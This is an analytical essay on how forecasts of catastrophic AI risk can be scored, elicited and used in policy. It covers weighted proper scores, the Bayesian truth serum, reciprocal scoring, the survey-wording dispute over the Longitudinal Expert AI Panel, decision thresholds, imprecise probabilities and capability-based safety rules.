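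Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis every year, goes unnoticed while the economy does well, and gets television interviews and sells books when a crisis comes. Tichy recommends sorting cases by the forecast and never by the outcome. Suppose forecasters give 1% to each of 1,000 possible accidents and ten happen. The forecasts were right as a group, since 1% of the accidents happened, but someone who looked only at those ten would see that the forecasters had rated each one very unlikely and conclude that they failed.

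### Weighted scores

An organiser may still have good reasons to care more about disasters than about ordinary days. Lerch and colleagues describe weighted scores that remain proper because they keep every case and put the weight on part of the outcome scale instead. The best known is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The squared term is therefore the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?", and the integral adds up the scores for all such questions. Setting w(z) to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it keeps only the questions about extremes.

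A simplified version for disasters could have forecasters give the probabilities that an event will kill more than 1 million, 10 million and 800 million people in a given decade. One forecaster says 10%, 3% and 1%, and an alarmist says 90%, 80% and 70%. If a disaster kills 20 million, the first forecaster scores 1.75 and the alarmist 0.54, where lower is better. In a quiet decade, the first scores 0.011 and the alarmist 1.94. Over nine quiet decades and one decade with such a disaster, the first forecaster's total is 1.85 and the alarmist's is 18.

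Weather forecasters use these scores routinely. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses one to test whether AI models predict extremes as well as traditional simulations, and its averages include cases in which nothing extreme happened. One weakness of these scores is that two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) addresses this by adding an unweighted score to the weighted one.

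A second weakness, which matters more for catastrophes, appears when no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above the threshold, and whoever put the least there scores best. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a fat tail. As they raised the threshold, their test stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured one whose tail was too thin. On a score that counted only AI disasters with more than 800 million deaths, Huang's 0% would have scored best in every year so far.

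For a yes-or-no question, an organiser can instead weight forecast errors by the decisions they affect. Suppose a precaution costs a share c of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is above c. Someone who says 0.1% when the risk is 1% gives bad advice only about precautions with a c between 0.1% and 1%. The Brier score is equivalent to adding up the losses from bad advice over every c from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so an error that affects less than a hundredth of that range hardly counts. The logarithmic score weights each c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 50 times as large at 0.5% as at 50%. Other weights give other proper scores, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews proposals to fit a score to the decision maker's costs. Such a score can make errors in small probabilities count for more, but using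 it still requires knowing the outcomes.

### Scores that nobody collects

Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, it won't pay anyone, so the employee earns the most by answering zero.

This is the opposite of the forecaster's dilemma, and the same formula applies. If the score matters only when there is no catastrophe, a is zero and the expected penalty is (1 − p)q², so the best report is q = 0 whether p is one in a million or 90%. The distortion is smaller for a disaster that some people survive. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 12% in a global catastrophe and expects a prize to be worth half as much after one, allowing for the chance of being dead. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the best report is 6.4%.

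This problem arises only when the chance of being scored depends on the outcome, not whenever that chance is small. Lehmann points out that multiplying a proper score by a constant leaves it proper, so an organiser could promise to check one question in ten at random without causing it.

In principle, an organiser can avoid it by paying first. Under the Brier score, a forecaster could receive 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the catastrophe happens and lose q² dollars if it doesn't. The organiser instead pays 1 − (1 − q)² to everyone at the start and asks for 2q back if the world survives. The expected gain is

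2q − q² − 2q(1 − p) = 2pq − q²,

which is largest at q = p. With a stake of $1,000, someone who says 10% gets $190 now and owes $200 later. If 10% is that person's credence, the expected repayment is $180, leaving a profit of $10. Saying 0% or 20% would bring an expected profit of nothing.

The amounts are small, and the scheme ignores interest and assumes that people pay their debts decades later. A forecaster who expects the world to end may also prefer money now. Most of today's forecasters will die before questions about 2100 can be settled, even if no catastrophe occurs.

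### The Bayesian truth serum

Another approach does without the outcome altogether. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person two things: their own answer to a multiple-choice question, and what share of the other respondents will choose each answer. For a respondent who chooses answer k, the score (here higher is better) is

ln(x_k / g_k) + α × sum over all answers j of x_j × ln(y_j / x_j).

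Here x_j is the share of people who chose answer j, y_j is the share this respondent predicted, g_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and α is a positive number the organiser sets. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the predictions averaged 25%. The first part of its score is about ln 2, or 0.69. If the predictions had averaged 75%, it would be about −0.41.

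Honest answers have higher expected scores because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose that experts worried about AI make up either 80% or 20% of their field, and everyone initially thinks the two equally likely. A worried expert now gives 80% to the first possibility and expects 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of colleagues to be worried. An unworried one expects 32%. If the true share is 80%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "worried" is 58%, so that answer scores ln(0.80 / 0.58), or 0.31, while "not worried" scores −0.62. If the true share is 20%, the scores are reversed. The worried expert therefore expects a score of 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.13 for telling the truth and −0.43 for lying.

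The argument assumes a large group of people who started with the same prior and all answer honestly. It also works only for fixed options, so a p(doom) would have to become a choice such as "below 1%", "1–10%" or "above 10%". *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train language models, notes that, according to Prelec, the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how opinion divides or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions probably apply to AI researchers, who have seen years of published surveys and can say 10% while imagining quite different disasters.

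Most experiments on the serum have not really tested it, because researchers usually tell participants that honest answers will earn the most and leave out the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. The assurance does tend to make people more truthful. In one experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, those only asked what they would give said 77%, and those who received the assurance said 47%. In another, participants who saw their scores but got no assurance still claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

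Related schemes have done worse. In 2014, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues paid people according to how their reports compared with those of other players. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and people on a flat fee were more truthful. After reviewing more than 25 such schemes, Lehmann concludes that organisations should not rely on them yet. The successes also involve getting people to report honestly what they already know, such as whether they recognise a name, while the larger difficulty with AI risk is that nobody knows the answer.

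### Predicting another group's answer

In reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and reward each person for a forecast close to the other team's median. They can then score a forecast about 2100 within days. The 2022 tournament on existential risk rewarded its long-range forecasts in a similar way.

According to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the hope is that each team will expect the other to work hard and get close to the truth, which makes looking for the truth its own best strategy. But this is not the only stable outcome. Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0 without effort, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains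 by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, only the third outcome is stable.

Forecasters may also leave out information that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find it. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. This argument applies to articles in foreign languages, but not to Hubinger's evidence from inside Anthropic, which outsiders cannot find.

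In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that the most accurate forecasters, judged by the Brier score, would win $100. They told a second group that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random.

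On the main measure, the median person's error was below the control group's average by 0.53 standard deviations with Brier scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 in the control group itself. The Brier and reciprocal results were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (0.51 against 0.61).

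Lehmann objects that this was not quite reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably trusted more than themselves, so aiming for the truth was an obvious strategy. Two teams of equals might behave differently. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams broadly agreed, but nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy, so their agreement does not show they were right.

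Other experiments have scored people against a stand-in for the truth. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, scored forecasters against an estimate made from the whole crowd's answers. On data from a geopolitical tournament, this method was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. The most relevant test is a 2025 study led by Pavel Atanasov. According to Lehmann, it found that such scores improved forecasts of low-probability events, relative to offering no reward, as much as the Brier score did. Participants in these studies had good reason to think that the crowd or the panel had relevant knowledge.

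### How a shared error survives

The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster receives a signal equal to the truth plus a random error that averages zero. Suppose instead that everyone's signal contains the same mistake. Write θ for the truth, b for the shared mistake and e_i for the personal error of forecaster i, whose forecast is then

f_i = θ + b + e_i.

In a large group the personal errors cancel, so the other team's median is close to θ + b. The forecaster's penalty is therefore about

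(f_i − (θ + b))² = e_i².

The mistake b has disappeared, and the score would be the same if b were zero or enormous.

Suppose both teams have read the same safety report, which puts the risk of some technology at 0.1% but omits a danger that makes the true risk 10%. Everyone says 0.1% and gets a perfect score. A forecaster who discovers the flaw and says 10% gets a penalty of (0.10 − 0.001)², or about 0.0098, and would have scored better by keeping quiet. The same thing would happen if both teams had overestimated the risk after reading the same frightening novel.

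Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a silver standard and say that organisers should trust them only where they help to predict things that can be checked. They plan to ask two versions of every question, one about the world and one about the other team's forecast, and to compare the scores as short-range answers come in. This can expose errors that also affect short-range questions, such as the 2022 tournament's underestimates of AI progress, but not errors that concern only superintelligence.

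### A share of the panel or a probability

A dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how easily a prediction about people's judgments can be mistaken for a prediction about events. In 2025 the panel received descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The organisers asked what percentage of the panellists would, in December 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a probability.

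*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the question had not asked for a probability. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The relation between the two quantities depends on how people expect the panel to vote. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid and 15% would choose it anyway. If p is the expert's credence in rapid progress, the expected share is

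0.80p + 0.15(1 − p).

An answer of 23% then implies a p of about 12%. If only 5% would choose it anyway, the same answer implies 24%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute planned to score the answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the expected share. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 15% for the first expert.

The institute chose this wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. The wording also keeps an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens from simply reporting that view. But one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. When the institute corrected its report, it maintained that the change did not affect the main findings, which also rested on other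 evidence.

The correction fixed the description of the answers, but nobody can tell which question each respondent was answering. One of the critics proposed asking experts for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for their prediction of the panel's vote. The organisers could score only the second answer, but readers would at least know what the first one meant. Respondents also give both answers under the truth serum.

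## Whether these numbers should guide decisions

Governments have to make decisions about AI decades before anyone could score a forecast for 2100. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that p(doom) should play no part in those decisions. They republished the essay in 2026, when such estimates were influencing public debate more than ever, and judged the new ones no more rigorous than the old.

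### Guesses and costly policies

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and considers it extremely valuable. Both think that forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, can help governments, because a forecaster can build up a record on them. Their argument concerns only existential risk and only public policy. It goes roughly like this:

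1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify any probability it relies on.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a theory, or by a good record of personal judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction through AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of it.
5. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting such an event.
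6. The probabilities are therefore guesses, and governments should not adopt costly policies, such as restricting AI development, because of them.

The third premise is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Insurers who use different records of car accidents might get answers that differ by 20%, which is close enough to set premiums. For AI, people have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as precedents, but the essay dismisses all three because they reveal nothing about whether people could control a superintelligence. Defenders of forecasting reply that probabilities can be useful without close precedents. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their figure rose to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing articles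 that ruled out an invasion. It began on 24 February. But those forecasters could watch an army gather, and they learned the outcome within weeks. The example supports forecasting unusual events when evidence keeps arriving, which may or may not be true of a catastrophe from AI.

The fourth premise is harder to answer. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. For AI, some researchers assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, that would not show whether anyone could control the machine. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on reasoning in the effective altruism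 movement, compares such forecasters to someone at a poker table who has never heard of a card game and should ask about the rules before calculating any odds. This is sound advice, but governments may have to make decisions about AI before they understand it well enough to estimate the odds.

For the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. If events of every probability are equally common, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. But the totals are so large because the two forecasters differ only on events below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. A test limited to rare events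 would need far fewer forecasts. Of 1,000 independent events with a true probability of 0.1%, about one should happen, while the forecaster who never goes below 1% would expect ten. A record of forecasts about dam failures could therefore reveal the habit, though a good record on dams would not prove any skill at forecasting AI risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. This reason is weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. They also note that a forecaster with a range does best to report its mean, and suggest that the median may be closer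 to what we mean by a belief. The mean is still the right number for a decision, as in the earlier example of a forecaster whose median was 0.1% but whose mean was 5.09%.

A reader who commented on the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably make the risk worse, as they also claim. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. That determines who has to give reasons first, but it does not show that the risk is small. People who never agreed to live alongside a superintelligence could appeal to the same liberal principle, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that building one is safe. Leaving out the number would not remove the guess either. A minister who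 calls the risk negligible is also estimating it, and listeners will interpret that word differently, as Kennedy and his generals did with "a fair chance".

### Which side of the line

A decision seldom needs a precise probability. It needs to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which the best choice changes. Suppose a measure costs a share c of the loss that a catastrophe would cause, and removes a share r of the risk p. It is worth taking if

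r × p > c, or p > c / r.

A measure that costs 0.5% of the loss and halves the risk is therefore worthwhile when the risk is above 0.005 / 0.5, or 1%. The sceptics in the 2023 study, with a median of 0.12%, should reject it, and the worried group, with 20%, should accept it. Pooling the two numbers gives a risk above 1% with either the geometric mean of the odds (1.7%) or the arithmetic mean (10.1%). The threshold depends on a measure's cost and how much it reduces the risk, so the answers can differ for other measures.

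| Cost, as a share of the loss (the measure halves the risk) | Pays above | 0.12% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5% | 1% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3% | 6% | no | no | yes | yes |
| 15% | 30% | no | no | no | no |

The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of more than 160, but the difference matters only for measures that cost between 0.06% and 10% of the loss. Both groups should support cheaper measures and reject more expensive ones. The choice of pooling rule matters over a smaller range, from about 0.9% to 5%.

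Within the disputed range, the two possible mistakes differ in size. If the true risk is 0.12%, taking the 0.5% measure wastes 0.44% of the loss. If it is 20%, refusing the measure forgoes a net gain of 9.5% of the loss. A government that averages the two probabilities should therefore take the measure unless it gives the worried group less than 4.4% of the weight. With the geometric mean, the worried group would need about 40% of the weight to justify the measure, and extremising the pooled odds could push the result back below the 1% break-even point. So even when the stakes are unequal, a government still has to decide how to pool the probabilities, but it can check whether the pooling method changes its decision.

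A 1% risk justifies far more spending than a 0.01% risk, though both sound small. As a rough illustration, if each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion. Halving a 1% risk is then worth $40 trillion, about a third of the world's yearly output, while halving a 0.01% risk is worth $400 billion. This dependence on the estimate alarms Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it would be very unwise to make world-changing decisions on numbers with no method behind them. They worry even more about people who also count all the future lives that extinction would prevent. On that view, the loss is so vast that any probability above zero makes the risk everyone's top priority, much as Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational. Counting only people alive today avoids that result, but a 1% risk would still justify enormous spending, and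 rightly so if the 1% were well founded.

They propose that governments adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better tests of AI systems might qualify, because they would also catch ordinary faults. But the rule would exclude the first measure in the table if its only benefit were reducing the risk, although even the sceptics should want that measure.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how much the measure reduces the risk, which p(doom) does not provide. Another reader's comment on the essay compares this with asteroids. The chance that a large one will strike the Earth is lower if people would try to divert it, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the lower figure that nobody needs to try. Forecasters can estimate the danger from asteroids without human action, but they cannot do this for AI, because human action creates the danger and because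 companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that works. The person described earlier who expected a 10% risk with or without a slowdown should pay nothing for one, while the person who expected 1% with it and 19% without should pay up to 18% of the loss. A government should therefore ask its experts to estimate the risk both with and without the measure.

People can estimate a risk well without knowing what form the danger will take. Harford retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to consider that laptops and game consoles might supply it. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI, and suspects it may be a way to avoid one.

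### Ranges instead of numbers

If 0.12% and 20% are both defensible, a government could adopt the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this state of mind to a committee whose members each have a precise set of probabilities and update them on evidence by Bayes' rule. The whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

James Joyce, whose accuracy argument for coherence appeared earlier, is among the philosophers who think this is sometimes the only reasonable response. He argues that someone with incomplete or ambiguous evidence should not spread probability evenly over the possibilities, because an even spread is a precise opinion that the evidence does not support. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on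 "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and dislikes betting on unknown odds, can have both preferences.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%, and you care only about money. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

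- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Bet A is attractive if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Your range extends well beyond both limits, so each bet seems optional and you may turn down both. That would be foolish, because you would give up a certain $5.

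A government could do the same with safeguards. Suppose it already pays 0.8% of the loss for an old safeguard that halves the risk, and a new one would also halve it for 0.5%. The government declines to scrap the old safeguard because the risk might be 20%, then declines to add the new one because the risk might be 0.12%. Each refusal is defensible if the government may rely on any probability in the range, yet it ends up paying 0.8% for protection it could have had for 0.5%.

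Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. You could bet as if the probability were the middle of your range, 45%, but then you would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and the range would make no difference. You could let each choice narrow your range, so that refusing Bet A made you more confident of rain, but your choice is not evidence about the weather. Or you could plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B has the same possible gains and losses whether or not you refused Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

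Limited forecasters can act before this dispute is settled. Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and he accepts that his argument does not count against theories of how less-than-ideal people should act on imprecise beliefs. A government can publish a range because that is an honest account of the evidence, and still use one probability from within it for all related decisions. That probability does not have to be uniquely correct to keep the government from refusing two offers that are good when taken together.

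### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report the strength of their evidence as well as a probability. If you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, 1/3 is a reasonable probability for rolling a star, because one of the three faces you have seen has one. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so your "belief" in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two measures how much you don't know about the die.

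For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the implied probability is C / (C + N). Two very different experts can then report the same p(doom):

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives a probability of 0.25, a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.25.
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of 0.25, a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997.

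One expert claims to understand the danger as well as a gambler understands a pair of dice, while another has almost no evidence either way. Sceptics who say 0.1% and worried people who say 25% can even have the same belief in catastrophe. In Lohn's example, the sceptics hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group holds [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both assign 0.0005 to catastrophe and differ only over how much evidence there is against it. Asking them about that evidence would be more useful than comparing their probabilities again.

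Combining several experts' beliefs this way is as troublesome as pooling. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, a standard rule gives a combined belief of 32%, because 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, is left as ignorance. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2%, and a rival rule gives a belief of 3% with a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that these numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

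The method helps decisions most when belief and plausibility are on the same side of the threshold for action. With a threshold of 1%, the first expert's triplet supports action on every measure. The second expert's belief is below 1% and the plausibility far above it, so the triplet does not settle whether to act. A government also could not set its priorities by plausibility alone, because plausibility is higher for dangers it knows less about, and would be very high for an alien invasion.

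### How far a number would move

Two people can give the same probability but differ in how readily they would change it. Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would change it little. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and to a coin that nobody has ever tossed. If each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row, the estimate rises to 50.5% for the first and 92% for the second.

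Resilience determines how much it is worth paying to find out more before deciding. The forecaster described earlier gives a 90% chance to a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance to a 50% risk, which averages to 5.09%. At that risk, the measure costing 0.5% of the loss is worth taking, with an expected net gain of about 2.05% of the loss. If a study could first reveal which risk is real, the government would buy the measure only in the dangerous case, and the expected gain would rise to 2.45%. The study is therefore worth up to 0.4% of the loss, nearly as much as the measure costs. It would be worth nothing to someone already sure the risk is 5.09%, and its value to this forecaster would fall if the catastrophe might happen before the results arrive.

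Experts can state how resilient their estimates are by saying what would change their minds. Suppose an AI might carry out a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid for a day. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks this is 1% likely by 2030, and a worried expert at 20% thinks it is 80% likely. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate can rise to at most 12% (0.12% / 1%) under the rules of probability, and the worried expert's to at most 25% (20% / 80%). Even if the sceptic moved only to 1.2%, both would be above the 1% line. They could therefore agree now that the government should take the measure if the attack occurs, without first settling anything about superintelligence.

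### Thresholds in published rules

Some industries write their safety limits as probabilities. Aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Ord and colleagues worked out a limit of the same kind for the Large Hadron Collider, about 1.5 in ten million.

Rules for the most capable AI models usually set limits on what a model can do instead. One test in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has developers define levels of risk by a model's capabilities. Developers may also include estimates of the risk.

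Companies can test a model's abilities today, which is a great advantage over estimating its p(doom). But somebody still has to judge which abilities make the danger too great. The abilities that led biosecurity specialists to raise their yearly estimate for a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% would be too dangerous for a society that tolerated a yearly risk of 1%, but not for one that tolerated 2%. If a company publishes only the list of abilities, outsiders have to guess how much risk it considered acceptable.

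The European code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the developer's assessment, but does not set its size. A margin is one way to deal with estimates that fall on both sides of a limit. With a limit of 1% and a tenfold margin, a developer would have to act at 0.1%, so even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would require action. In effect, the developer would always act on the higher estimates. That is easy to defend for a small precaution, such as an extra round of tests, but much harder for a halt to development.
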